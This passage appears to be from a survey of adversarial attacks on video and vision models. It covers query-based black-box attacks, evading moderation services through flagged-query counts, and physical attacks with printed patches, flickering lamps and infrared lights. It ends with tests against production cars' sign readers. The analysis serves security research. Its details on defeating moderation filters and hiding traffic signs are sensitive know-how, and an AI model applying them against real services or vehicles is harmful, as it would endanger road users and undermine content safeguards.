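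The attack was tested on two models. I3D is a 3D convolutional network, and CNN+LSTM runs an image network on each frame and a recurrent network over the results. Both returned the top label and its probability. The attacker could change each value by up to 0.05 and make up to 300,000 queries per clip. The table gives average queries on UCF-101, with success rates in brackets. The first two rows are versions of the attack that do not use image networks.

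| What NES estimates | I3D, any wrong label | I3D, chosen label | CNN+LSTM, any wrong label | CNN+LSTM, chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value separately | 11,571 (98%) | 104,986 (96%) | 12,628 (100%) | 159,723 (60%) |
| Random groups of values | 5,143 (98%) | 67,909 (96%) | 8,674 (100%) | 147,322 (46%) |
| Blocks, with image networks (V-BAD) | 3,642 (100%) | 60,687 (98%) | 784 (100%) | 84,294 (93%) |

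The averages leave out failed attacks, which flatters the first two rows in the last column.

In the first row of their results, Jiang and colleagues estimated every value separately and needed about 105,000 queries to reach a chosen label on I3D. That is roughly twice the median that Ilyas and colleagues needed for images with the same limit and the same kind of answer, which suggests a much smaller gap than the roughly hundredfold increase Jiang and colleagues expected. The number of values in a clip greatly overstates the difficulty because the attacker needs only a direction that helps a little.

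The gradient estimates were poor. V-BAD's had an average cosine of 0.0047 with the true gradient, and estimates made without blocks averaged 0.0030. (The formula above predicts 0.0032 for the latter if the clips had the usual 224 by 224 pixels.) The direction taken from the image networks alone had a cosine of −0.0003, so it pointed very slightly the wrong way. This does little harm, because a negative weight reverses a block. The networks' useful contribution is probably the pattern within each block.

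The attacker's three networks helped far more against CNN+LSTM than against I3D. V-BAD needed 90% fewer queries than random groups did against CNN+LSTM, but only 30% fewer against I3D. CNN+LSTM contains a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet, and one of the attacker's networks was a ResNet-50 trained on the same images. As in pure transfer attacks, having a network similar to the target helps a lot.

### Choosing frames and regions

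An attack can also shrink the search by leaving most of the clip unchanged. In *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2019) start from the difference between the clip and a clip with another label. They remove this difference from one frame at a time and check whether the model still gives the wrong label, and with what probability. The attack leaves out frames where this has little effect. A standard saliency detector, which needs no queries, then limits the changes to the most conspicuous parts of the remaining frames, and OPT searches for a perturbation within those parts.

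Against C3D, a 3D convolutional recogniser, on 16-frame clips from UCF-101, plain OPT needed a median of 17,998 queries to cause any wrong label. Altering only selected frames reduced this to 16,292, and restricting the changes to selected regions as well reduced it to 12,940. Every attack succeeded. The average change over the whole clip fell from 4.3 brightness levels to 3.0, but over the altered pixels alone it rose from 4.3 to 5.5.

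In targeted attacks, which aim for a chosen label, the search for key frames took about 40% of all queries. Frame selection alone raised their median query count from 207,945 to 313,229, but adding region selection lowered it to 167,217.

Wang, Sha and Yang (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Sparse Black-box Adversarial Attack on Video Recognition Models*, trained a network to choose which frames to perturb. The network receives a reward whenever it drops a frame and the clip is still misclassified. They also replaced OPT with Sign-OPT. Their comparison is the most useful one in this literature because all four attacks faced the same targets and aimed for the same average change (3 levels for untargeted attacks). LRCN is another recogniser that combines an image network with a recurrent one, and HMDB-51 is a set of about 7,000 clips in 51 classes. The table gives mean queries per clip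 for untargeted attacks, all of which succeeded.

| Attack | C3D, UCF-101 | LRCN, UCF-101 | C3D, HMDB-51 | LRCN, HMDB-51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT on the whole clip | 54,314 | 12,012 | 21,328 | 24,857 |
| OPT with heuristic selection | 49,649 | 12,585 | 29,071 | 29,340 |
| Sign-OPT on the whole clip | 13,306 | 4,945 | 4,274 | 4,458 |
| Sign-OPT with learned selection | 4,173 | 2,202 | 2,637 | 2,704 |

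Heuristic selection needed more queries than plain OPT in three of these four tests, and in all four tests with a chosen label. Its advantage in the original study may depend on using medians and on where each search stops. Switching from OPT to Sign-OPT cut queries by 59% to 82% without any selection, and learned selection then cut the remaining queries by 38% to 69%. On HMDB-51, most of the improvement came from Sign-OPT's better estimator.

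The counts also exclude the roughly 17,600 queries to the target used to train the selection network. Compared with plain Sign-OPT, the network saves enough queries to offset its training after two clips for C3D on UCF-101 and after eleven for either recogniser on HMDB-51.

### TenAd's 243 numbers

*TenAd* keeps all the frames but restricts the shape of the perturbation. The attacker chooses four short lists of numbers: one per column, one per row, one per colour and one per frame. The change to any value is the product of its four entries:

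$$\delta_{x,y,c,t} = a_x\, b_y\, k_c\, d_t .$$

The perturbation is a rank-1 tensor, meaning that each of its values is the product of one entry from each of four lists. The lists cover height, width, colour channel and frame, so for the 602,112-value clip they have 112 + 112 + 3 + 16 = 243 entries in total. The same coloured grid of stripes appears in every frame, and only its strength and sign vary. The attacker searches for the four lists with a version of OPT, using only the model's top label.

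On C3D, the attack fooled the recogniser on 98.1% of UCF-101 clips and 99.2% of HMDB-51 clips, with a mean of only about 22 queries. A single distance measurement in OPT can take ten queries, so the attack succeeds very early in the search, and the starting pattern must account for most of its success. A random rank-1 pattern of the same size would be a useful control. If that also fooled C3D, the result would reflect C3D's sensitivity to stripes more than the effectiveness of the search.

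For UCF-101, the paper reports an average change of 68.6 levels over the whole clip but 4.29 over the altered frames. The two figures should be equal because the attack alters every frame. The larger is about 16 times the smaller, which suggests that it is a sum over 16 frames and that the smaller is the more plausible average.

The altered clips may not all be valid videos. The paper's formulation does not keep pixel values in range. In one example, the paper adds 256 to every value and describes the result as almost indistinguishable from the original. In ordinary 8-bit storage, adding 256 returns each value to its original, so the picture would look the same, but no normal video file could deliver the altered values to a recogniser.

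The paper's comparison with earlier attacks is hard to use because query counts for the same attack differ so much between studies. It reports 71,481 queries and 87% success for V-BAD on C3D, while Jiang and colleagues needed 3,642 on I3D and always succeeded. For heuristic selection on C3D and HMDB-51, it reports 5,948 queries, while Wang and colleagues report 29,071. Query counts from different papers therefore can't be used to rank the attacks. *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes high query numbers as an unsolved problem, despite repeated attempts to narrow the search.

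### Steps without a gradient

A classical flow algorithm or a video codec does not stop a query attack, because the target runs that step itself and the attacker only reads the result. NES does not even need the loss to be smooth. It estimates the gradient of the average loss over a small cloud of clips around $x$, which equals

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}\big[F(x+\sigma u)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(x+\sigma u)\,u\big].$$

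The right-hand side contains no derivative of $F$. A jump in $F$ becomes a slope in the average.

Flat stretches do increase the number of queries the attack needs. Suppose again that a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth, and that a pixel is at 0.52. With $\sigma = 0.01$, the changes almost never reach the threshold at 0.55, so both answers in a pair are the same and the attacker learns nothing about that pixel. With $\sigma = 0.05$, the changes often cross the threshold, but the estimate then covers a wider neighbourhood and is a worse guide to the next step.

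Ordinary video files already round pixels in this way. Ilyas and colleagues used a $\sigma$ of 0.001 in their classifier experiments, about a quarter of one level out of 255. If the attacker had to save each picture with 8 bits per value, only about one value in 20 would change. V-BAD's targeted version used a $\sigma$ of one millionth, and rounding would erase its changes. These experiments fed unrounded numbers to the target, which an outsider uploading files cannot do.

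Random outputs also increase the number of queries an attack needs, but they don't prevent it, because the attacker can average the results of repeated queries. If the target's score varies between identical queries by ten times the difference the attacker wants to measure, the attacker has to repeat each query about 100 times to reduce the noise to the size of that difference.

### One detector, two kinds of attack

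*FrameShield* is one of the few papers to compare gradient and query attacks on the same video model. The model, which was trained on attacked videos, gives each frame of surveillance footage an anomaly score to detect unusual events such as accidents and fights. The gradient attack was PGD with 1,000 steps. The query attacks were NES and Bandit, which carries information over from one gradient estimate to the next. The table gives the AUC, the chance in per cent that the model scores a random abnormal frame above a random normal one, where guessing gives 50.

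| Attack | TAD | UCF-Crime | MSAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 80.2 | 78.9 |
| PGD with gradients | 77.2 | 78.7 | 76.2 |
| NES | 84.2 | 79.8 | 78.4 |
| Bandit | 83.5 | 79.3 | 77.9 |

On TAD, a set of traffic videos, NES did 11% as much damage as PGD, and Bandit did 20% as much. On UCF-Crime, Bandit did 60% as much damage as PGD. Neither query attack beat PGD, so this test gives no sign of blocked gradients.

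The gap shows how far these two searches fell short, and it would narrow with more queries, since NES approaches the true gradient as the number of pairs grows. It was measured only on a model trained to resist attacks. PGD reduced the AUC of seven other detectors to about 12 or less, but the study did not try query attacks on them, so it does not show whether an ordinary detector is much safer from black-box attacks than from white-box ones. PGD was also limited to changes of half a brightness level, which an 8-bit file cannot store.

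### Price, suspicion and silence

Money is seldom the main obstacle. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues cited a commercial image filter that charged $2.40 per thousand queries. At that price, their label-only attack would have cost about $6,500 per image, and their attack using full scores about $28. Rate limits slow attacks. At one clip per second, the 54,314 queries that OPT needed for C3D would take 15 hours, while Sign-OPT with learned selection would take 70 minutes.

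A moderation service can also respond to what the attacker uploads. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) counted the queries that such a service would flag because it still recognises the forbidden content. They used an image classifier and treated each picture's original label as forbidden. The table gives the median number of queries needed to reduce the median change to a set size. That size is different for RayS than for the other four attacks, so the percentages are easier to compare than the totals.

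| Attack | Share flagged | Flagged queries | All queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 84% | 3,843 | 4,555 |
| RayS | 74% | 244 | 328 |
| HopSkipJump | 54% | 953 | 1,752 |
| Sign-OPT | 53% | 1,528 | 2,873 |
| OPT | 51% | 4,975 | 9,731 |

If a service closed an account after ten flagged uploads, an attacker would lose 25 accounts on one picture even with RayS. Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned several of these attacks and cut the flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, generally by making more queries in total, so the original attacks' counts of flagged queries are not a lower limit.

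These studies don't report a comparable count of flagged queries for video, but the methods allow some estimates. V-BAD's untargeted version starts from the original clip and stops as soon as the label changes. If the original label were the forbidden one, nearly all of its 784 queries against CNN+LSTM would be flagged. The video attacks built on OPT and Sign-OPT would probably have about half their queries flagged, as on images.

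Debenedetti and colleagues also used RayS, with properly rounded pictures, to attack a commercial detector of sexual images. After 172 flagged queries per picture, the median change was still 32 levels, large enough to notice. They think rounding probably explains why this detector was so much harder to evade than their laboratory models.

A service could also look for query attacks by comparing each upload with recent ones, since such an attack uploads hundreds or thousands of almost identical clips. This might expose the attack long before it succeeds. *TenAd* describes its 22 queries as practically invisible to many defences. That is plausible, but neither that study nor the other video experiments here tested an attack against such a check.

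An attacker usually gets no answers to queries from a stranger's car or a closed security camera. Watching whether the car brakes would give one bit per attempt, and at one attempt per minute, 4,173 attempts would take 70 hours. The result would still be useless on the road, because V-BAD, TenAd and the frame-selection attacks all produce frame-specific perturbations. These query attacks threaten services that accept uploaded files. Debenedetti and colleagues note that they also suit someone who has the device in hand, such as a phone or a self-driving system. That attacker has no account to lose, but would have to search for a universal perturbation or a patch.

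## Physical trials

To mislead a camera they don't control, attackers have to change the scene or its light, usually with a pattern prepared in advance, whereas they can edit every pixel of a file they upload. Researchers have run far fewer physical experiments than digital ones, and the results are often hard to compare. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) notes that most earlier real-world patch tests were limited and only showed examples, and *AdvScene* (2026) still calls the evaluation of physical attacks limited.

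### From the pattern to the pixels

A printer cannot reproduce every colour on a screen, and a camera then changes the printed colours again. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports that 99.34% of pixels differed between digital patches and their printed versions, though this figure does not measure how large the differences were. Camera noise also changed pixel values between two consecutive recordings of the same scene. In *Breaking the Illusion* (2024), a photographed patch had less saturated colours than the original.

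A printed patch shows less detail in the image as the camera moves away. If a patch is 100 pixels wide at two metres, with stripes four pixels wide, then at ten metres it is 20 pixels wide and its stripes, now 0.8 pixels wide, blur into grey. Zheng and colleagues photographed a printed patch designed to hide people from an object detector and found that it worked less well at longer range and in brighter light. The detector's average precision rose from 60% at the closest range to 85% at nine metres. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes flat patches as effective only when they face the camera, because from the side the camera may see only a distorted part of the pattern.

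In video, a printed patch changes position, size and shape from one frame to the next as the camera moves past it, and movement during the exposure blurs its fine detail. When Ranjan and colleagues trained their digital patches, they avoided these effects by pasting each patch identically into both frames.

Attacks with light also depend on timing. Many cameras read their sensors row by row, so different rows record slightly different moments. A lamp that flickers faster than people can see may be on for some rows and off for others, which leaves dark stripes across the frame. *State-of-the-art optical-based physical adversarial attacks for deep learning computer vision systems* (2023) describes attacks on face recognition that exploit these stripes. The stripes would distort an attack meant to tint the whole frame evenly. The attacker also rarely knows when each frame begins.

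### Optimisation over random transformations

The usual answer to these problems is to simulate them while computing the pattern. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced expectation over transformation (EOT), the averaging method that researchers later used against randomised defences. Let $x$ be the original surface of an object, $x'$ the altered one and $y$ the label the attacker wants. Each transformation $t$, drawn at random from a set $T$, represents one way a camera might see the object. The attacker maximises

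$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y \mid t(x')) \;-\; \lambda\, d\big(t(x'),\, t(x)\big)\big].$$

The first term rewards the wrong label. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises visible changes. The distance $d$ measures these changes after the transformation, as the camera would see them. At each step, the program draws several transformations, computes the gradient through each and averages the results.

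Maximising the average log-probability across viewpoints favours patterns that work from every viewpoint over patterns that work very well from only one. Suppose pattern A gives the target label a probability of 0.9 from the front and 0.01 from the side, while pattern B gives it 0.5 from both. The average log-probability is −2.36 for A and −0.69 for B, so the attacker chooses B.

Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with adversarial patterns and took 100 photographs of each from many viewpoints. An image classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16 and recognised it in two. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59, gave it another wrong label in 31 and recognised it in ten. It recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time. The printer's colour errors were large, but the patterns still worked because the simulation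 used to compute them had included random colour shifts. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* concludes that attackers must compute their patterns in the physical world. The turtle is a counterexample, at least for still photographs, because its pattern was computed in simulation.

EOT doesn't guarantee that an attack will work from views outside the simulated set, and a wider set generally requires a more visible change. For video, each transformation also has to cover the object's whole path past the camera. In *Across Viewpoints and Time*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) built this requirement into an attack that uses one printed texture on a flat surface. For every training clip, they tracked such a surface and calculated how the texture would look in each frame, including when a hand covered part of it.

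They found that the gradients from different clips often conflict, so their method first makes the model's internal features for different attacked clips more alike, then optimises for wrong answers. They had the weights of every model they attacked and computed a separate texture for each.

The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, for the video model V-JEPA2-L on the researchers' own recordings. They used the model both to recognise actions and to predict the next one. The rates cover only answers that were correct before the attack.

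| Texture | Predicting the next action | Recognising the action |
|---|---|---|
| EOT, inserted digitally | 29.7 | 21.2 |
| EOT, printed and filmed | 28.6 | 23.1 |
| New method, inserted digitally | 32.4 | 25.8 |
| New method, printed and filmed | 32.1 | 28.2 |

Printing and filming made little difference, so a good simulation of the path seems to deal with most of the physical problems. About 70% of the attacks still failed. In the printed test of action prediction, the new method's lead over EOT was small, at 3.5 percentage points. That would be two or three clips if the test counted about 74, as a related digital test did.

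Unfamiliar scenes and camera paths reduced success more than printing did. In that digital test, EOT's success rate fell from 32.4% on training clips and paths to 16.2% when both were new, and the new method's fell from 40.5% to 28.8%. Accounting for the texture's motion during training mattered even more. On unseen kitchen videos, the full method succeeded on 26.1% of clips, a version trained with the texture fixed in the centre of the picture on 10.9%, and a random texture on 4.7%. Strong blur weakened the attack, while changes in brightness, noise and JPEG compression had little effect.

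An attacker could plausibly have the access this attack assumes if a product uses a model with public weights and the attacker knows which one. The attacker also needs a chance to attach the texture to something the camera will see, but does not need the victim's video.

### A printed patch and a flow network

Ranjan and colleagues ran the first physical test on optical flow, in 2019. They printed the patch they had optimised on FlowNet2 and PWC-Net together, placed it in a scene, filmed it and ran FlowNetC and FlowNet2 on the video. They show one scene in the paper but do not state how many they filmed. They present the results as flow images and a video, and do not report a measured error.

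In the pictured scene, the patch badly disturbs FlowNetC's flow estimates, but the disturbance disappears when a person stands in front of the patch. This serves as a control and suggests that the patch caused the disturbance. Ranjan and colleagues observed that the attack worked equally well on FlowNetC whether or not the camera moved, but worked better on FlowNet2 when the camera was moving.

Measuring the patch's effect on the predicted flow would not have required special equipment. When neither the camera nor the scene moves, the correct flow is zero everywhere, so the average length of the predicted vectors is the average error. Filming with the patch covered and then uncovered would have shown how much of that error the patch caused. Estimating how often the attack works would also have required tests in several scenes, at several distances and angles. The pictured patch is near the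 centre of the frame, where the digital version had been most effective.

As in the digital test with the same patch, the attacker already had some familiarity with both FlowNet2 and FlowNetC. Ranjan and colleagues do not report testing the printed patch on PWC-Net or the other networks that had resisted the digital patch.

The assumed access is easy to get outside a laboratory. The attacker needs public weights, a printer and a place to put the print, and never has to touch the target. The attack also assumes that the target still uses a network like FlowNetC, which is less plausible. Against most later designs, the digital patch did little damage even when the attacker had the weights, and printing is unlikely to make it stronger.

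### Flickering light

Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, attacked action recognisers by changing only the colour of the light. In the digital version, the attacker adds the same three offsets, one each for red, green and blue, to every pixel in a frame, and can change them from frame to frame. A 90-frame clip for I3D, the recogniser in their main experiments, has more than 13 million pixel values, but the attacker chooses only 270 numbers.

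With a separate flicker pattern for each clip, the attack fooled I3D every time, with an average change of 1% of the brightness range. A universal pattern fooled it on 93.0% of unseen clips, but the flicker was much more visible, with an average change of 15.5%. That pattern also has to start at the same moment as the clip, and an attacker who never sees the frames cannot synchronise a lamp with them. Pony and colleagues therefore computed another pattern while shifting it by a random number of frames at every step, which amounts to EOT over time. It succeeded on 83.1% of clips regardless of when it started, with an average change of 18.0%.

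They also tested transfer between three recognisers, R3D, R(2+1)D and MC3. The table gives percentage success rates for digital attacks that may change each value by at most 20% of the range. The first column of figures is for the most successful of three kinds of random flicker.

| Tested on | Random flicker | Made on another recogniser | Made on the same recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| R3D | 57.6 | 70.4 to 74.6 | 90.3 |
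| R(2+1)D | 42.0 | 55.8 to 58.5 | 79.0 |
| MC3 | 47.1 | 59.2 to 60.7 | 77.1 |

A pattern optimised on R(2+1)D fools R3D 74.6% of the time, compared with 90.3% for a pattern optimised on R3D itself. Comparing these two rates overstates the transfer, because random flicker already fools R3D on more than half of the clips. Optimising on R3D raises the rate 33 percentage points above that of random flicker, while the transferred pattern raises it 17 points, or about half as much. The proportion is slightly lower for the other two recognisers.

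All three recognisers are 18-layer versions of ResNet trained on the same videos, so this test measures transfer between closely related models. The patterns also started at the same time as the clips. An attacker using a lamp against an unfamiliar model may get worse results.

Pony and colleagues tested their attack on I3D with a colour-changing bulb in a room where a person performed actions in front of a camera. In one version, they filmed the scene beforehand, computed a flicker pattern for that recording and played it in a similar scene, with the person in a different position and different clothes. In the other, they used a universal pattern and assumed no knowledge of the scene. In the one case they plot, I3D correctly recognises ironing until the flicker starts, then switches to "drawing". The switch takes a few seconds because I3D classifies the last 90 frames together, and at 25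 frames per second the flicker takes 3.6 seconds to fill them.

Pony and colleagues demonstrate the physical attack with videos but report no success rate for it. The 93.0% and 83.1% are both digital results. They also report no physical test with random flicker. In the digital test, random flicker fooled I3D on up to 48% of clips, so a few successful recordings cannot show how much the optimised pattern contributed.

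A real lamp also differs from the digital model, which adds the same amount to every pixel. How much a lamp brightens a surface depends on how reflective the surface is and how far it is from the lamp. If the lamp raises a white wall by 40 brightness levels, it may raise a nearby jacket that reflects a tenth as much light by only about four. A lamp can darken the scene only by dimming light it already provides. Sunlight or other lamps would weaken the effect.

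The attacker therefore needs to control an important light in the room and have the weights of the recogniser or a closely related model. A tenant, an employee or someone who has taken over a smart bulb might control such a light, but a passer-by in a sunny street would not. Pony and colleagues acknowledge that people can see the universal pattern, but consider it relevant where no one is watching or where an observer would take it for an ordinary lighting fault.

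### Weather in a renderer

In *Distracting Downpour*, Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn (2023) computed the snow, rain, sparks and fog most damaging to optical flow networks. These effects were computer-generated and added to existing frames, so the experiment was digital rather than physical. They write that manipulating real weather is "clearly impossible" and present the attack as a test of worst-case conditions.

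Their simulation places thousands of particles in a 3D scene. It moves each one between the two frames, allows for the camera's own motion and draws the particle in both images. The attacker can then adjust the positions, colours and transparency of the particles. To compute gradients, every step of the drawing has to respond smoothly to these adjustments. One obvious problem is that a snowflake disappears abruptly when it passes behind a wall. Schmalfuss and colleagues replace this jump with a gradual fade. If the flake is at distance $d$ and the nearest surface at distance $D$, the visible share of the flake is

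$$V = \frac{1}{1+e^{\beta(d-D)}} .$$

With $\beta = 250$, a flake 0.02 units in front of the wall is 99% visible, almost as in reality. With $\beta = 30$, it is 65% visible, which is less realistic but gives a useful slope over a wider range. Rendering uses $\beta = 250$ and the gradient computation uses $\beta = 30$, an approach similar to BPDA.

The next table shows how far, in pixels, snow moved each network's flow from its prediction on the unaltered frames of the film Sintel. The last column is for PCFA, the strong full-access attack that changes individual pixels.

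| Network | Random snow | Optimised snow | PCFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNet2 | 11.95 | 16.83 | 11.77 |
| Robust FlowNetC | 10.29 | 16.28 | 13.82 |
| SpyNet | 6.75 | 9.94 | 7.83 |
| RAFT | 5.03 | 10.32 | 12.96 |
| GMA | 4.14 | 9.85 | 12.83 |
| FlowFormer | 3.27 | 7.10 | 14.68 |

Random snow, without an attacker, causes between 42% and 71% of the shift that optimised snow causes. The ranking of the networks also changes with the attack. FlowFormer's output shifts most under PCFA and least under snow. Robust FlowNetC, designed to resist patches, is among the worst in snow.

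Not all of these shifts are errors, because falling snow itself moves. A network that correctly detects the flakes also changes its prediction. Schmalfuss and colleagues found traces of individual flakes in the output of RAFT and FlowFormer. They avoid measuring error against the true flow because that flow is ambiguous for blurred, half-transparent particles.

In this study, adding random snow to half of one set of RAFT's training frames reduced the shift under optimised snow from 9.93 pixels to 3.76 and slightly improved accuracy on ordinary frames. It did not reduce the shift under optimised fog.

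The attack is implausible as a threat model because the attacker would need to know the network's weights, both frames, the distance to every surface and the camera's movement, and to control each snowflake. One advantage of using it as a test for developers is that snow occurs naturally, although the optimised arrangement would be extremely unlikely to occur by chance.

### Infrared light and a genetic search

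*Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks* uses infrared lights on a moving object to make it vanish from the flow field or to scramble its estimated motion. The lights change brightness between frames to break brightness constancy. The attack treats everything between the lights and the recorded frame as a step with no gradient, rather than simulating the physical process.

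The attacker first runs a genetic search in a setting that matches the attack site. With the object held still, the program displays a set of brightness patterns one after another, films each and scores the victim network's flow. It keeps the most successful patterns, mixes them, makes random changes and repeats. The search is too slow for a moving object, so the attacker uses the results to train a small network that produces each pattern from the previous one. During the attack, that network receives neither the camera's frames nor the victim's flow.

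The search automatically accounts for the real lights, surface and camera noise, which a renderer can only approximate. But its results apply only to the conditions in which it ran, whereas EOT can cover thousands of simulated conditions with little effort.

The main measure, "invisibility", reaches 1 when the flow field is blank. With RAFT set to 12 rounds of refinement, the attack raised the score from 0.820 to 0.919, closing about 55% of the gap to 1. The score was already high without an attack, probably because most of the picture was motionless background. With only five rounds, the attack raised the score much less, from 0.900 to 0.935.

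The paper defines a second score, meant to measure how chaotic the flow is, as one minus the average variation within small areas. A smooth or blank field gets a high score and a chaotic one a low score, so the score is poor evidence of scrambled motion.

The attack worked best in moderate light. In bright light the infrared contributed too little, and in dim light the networks performed poorly even without an attack. On RAFT, invisibility fell from 0.929 for an object moving at 6 centimetres per second to 0.838 at 33 centimetres per second. Faster objects produce longer flow vectors, so the unattacked score would probably have fallen too, but the paper does not report it for each speed. Results varied little at distances between 30 and 120 centimetres.

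All the trials took place on a small indoor track, with a plastic plate as the moving object. The top speed was about 1.2 kilometres per hour, well below walking pace. The paper justifies using a plate by arguing that flow networks respond to the movement of pixels, not to shape or colour. But shape and material affect how a surface reflects light, so a curved, shiny car could produce different results.

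The attack also requires a camera that records infrared. Ordinary colour cameras usually have a filter that blocks it, and many security cameras move the filter aside only at night. The paper's claim that most cameras lack an infrared filter because they are designed to work in low light is therefore too general.

The search needs the victim model's complete flow field for every pattern it tries, and a thief would not get that from a shop's security system. The thief could run the search on a public copy of RAFT instead, but the attack would then have to transfer to the shop's model, which the study did not test. The changes in brightness also have to match the timing of the camera's frames, and the experiments used one camera with a known frame rate.

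The paper does not report how well a plain alternation of bright and dim light would work. The genetic search starts from patterns close to that alternation, and removing the reward for large brightness changes weakened the attack more than removing either of the other two rewards. If simple flicker accounts for most of the attack's effect, an attacker might not need the victim's output, and the threat would be more plausible than it appears from the study's method.

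The paper presents the attack as a danger to traffic monitoring and burglar alarms, but its experiments test only the effect on the flow field. No tracker, alarm, drone or vehicle acted on the altered flow, so the effect on such a system is unknown.

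## Tests of complete and commercial systems

A wrong flow field or label does harm only if the rest of the system acts on it. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) criticizes the whole field for mostly attacking stand-alone models, when real attackers face the larger systems that contain them. A few groups have tested such systems, including cars and drones sold to the public. Most of the attacks on cars failed, but a printed umbrella worked against all three drones tested.

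### Between the network and the product

As a car approaches a stop sign that an attacker has altered, its detector looks for signs in each camera frame. Tracking software links the detections over time and may ignore one that appears only briefly, or remember one after the sign has left the picture. The car may compare the result with a map or another sensor. A planner then decides whether to brake, and a driver may be watching the road.

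An error can disappear at any of these stages. If the detector misses the sign in ten frames and finds it in the eleventh, the car can still stop in time. A driver who sees the sign can brake even if the software never finds it. Other sensors help only if they measure what the camera got wrong. Radar, for example, can confirm that there is a vehicle ahead, but it can't read a speed limit.

Later stages can also make an error worse. If a drone's tracker misjudges a person's size and the drone flies towards them as a result, the attacker's pattern fills more of the next frame. Tests on recorded video cannot capture this feedback because the model's output does not change the recording. The laboratory trials on optical flow and action recognition did not capture it either, because nothing in them acted on the network's output.

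### Rules that require several detections

Suppose a product acts on a sign only after detecting it in $k$ consecutive frames. The sign is in view for 30 frames, about one second, and an attack has an independent 50% chance of working on each frame. An attacker creating a false sign needs $k$ consecutive successes within the 30 frames, while an attacker hiding a real sign has to prevent the detector from finding it in any $k$ consecutive frames.

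For $k = 3$, let $a_n$ be the number of sequences of $n$ frames without three detections in a row. Each sequence of three or more frames starts with zero, one or two detections and then a miss, so

$$a_n = a_{n-1} + a_{n-2} + a_{n-3}, \qquad a_0 = 1,\; a_1 = 2,\; a_2 = 4 .$$

This gives $a_{30} = 98{,}950{,}096$ out of $2^{30}$ equally likely sequences, so the real sign stays hidden about 9% of the time. At a 50% success rate, the same count applies to the false sign, so the product accepts it about 91% of the time.

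| Consecutive detections required | Product accepts a false sign | Real sign stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 100% | almost 0% |
| 3 | 91% | 9% |
| 5 | 37% | 63% |

A stricter rule protects against false signs but makes real ones easier to hide. The attack's success rate per frame also matters a great deal. If a hiding attack works on 90% of frames instead of 50%, the three-frame rule leaves the sign hidden 97.5% of the time.

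Real frames are unlikely to be independent, because neighbouring frames show almost the same picture. An attack that works on one will probably work on the next. In the extreme case, the attack works on all 30 frames in half of the approaches and on none in the other half, so its success rate is 50% under every rule in the table. When a single detection is enough, assuming independence overstates the danger from false signs and understates the danger from hidden ones.

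### Four production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, on four production cars. They chose the cars from five recent models by Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai but did not disclose which four they tested or which results belong to which car. The attacks use printed patches to hide a sign from a detector. Wang and colleagues had no access to the cars' software, so they computed the patches on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN.

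Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, with one car doing both. These five pairs of car and sign, together with the three attacks and two surrogates, gave 30 combinations. Wang and colleagues drove past each altered sign three times. They counted an attack as successful if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it.

Only two of the 30 combinations worked, and both kept the same car from detecting the stop sign in all three runs. The success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models in the original papers. Those earlier rates poorly predicted which attacks would work on the cars. RP2 had transferred only 18.9% of the time but worked on one car, while FTE had transferred 89.8% of the time and failed in every run.

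With only three runs per combination, an attack that works half the time would still have a one-in-eight chance of failing all three. But the attacks failed in every run for 28 combinations, so a high success rate across these cars is very unlikely.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had earlier reported that black-box attacks consistently fooled the sign reader of a commercial car. The two studies are compatible, because success against one system is weak evidence about others. In the later tests, even the car that missed the stop sign recognised every altered speed limit sign.

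#### Memory of past signs

Wang and colleagues suggest that memory partly explains the failures. To test this, they showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. An attack on such a car has to hide the sign during the whole approach, because a single detection is enough for the car to store it.

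If the approach gives the car $m$ separate chances, and the attack hides the sign on chance $j$ with probability $p_j$, then under independence

$$P(\text{sign stays hidden}) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} p_j , \qquad m = \frac{d}{vt} .$$

Here $d$ is the distance over which the detector can detect the sign, $v$ is the car's speed and $t$ is the time the car needs to register a sign. Wang and colleagues applied this formula to attacks on research detectors whose weights they had. The table gives the percentage of frames in which each attack hid a stop sign at each distance, and the attack's estimated success rate against a car with memory.

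| Distance to the sign | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8 | 84.6 | 88.9 |
| 5–10 m | 10.0 | 56.6 | 57.1 |
| 10–15 m | 23.8 | 82.0 | 13.6 |
| 15–20 m | 65.4 | 99.2 | 3.1 |
| 20–25 m | 99.9 | 100 | 47.8 |
| 25–30 m | 100 | 100 | 74.5 |
| Average over all distances | 56.8 | 87.1 | 47.5 |
| Estimated success against a car with memory | 6.6 | 45.1 | 5.2 |

The last row is an average over several speeds and over values of $t$ from 0.05 to 1 second, and the result depends heavily on $t$. At 35 miles per hour, the formula gives RP2 a success rate of about 20% if the car needs one second to register a sign, and less than 1% if it needs a third of a second.

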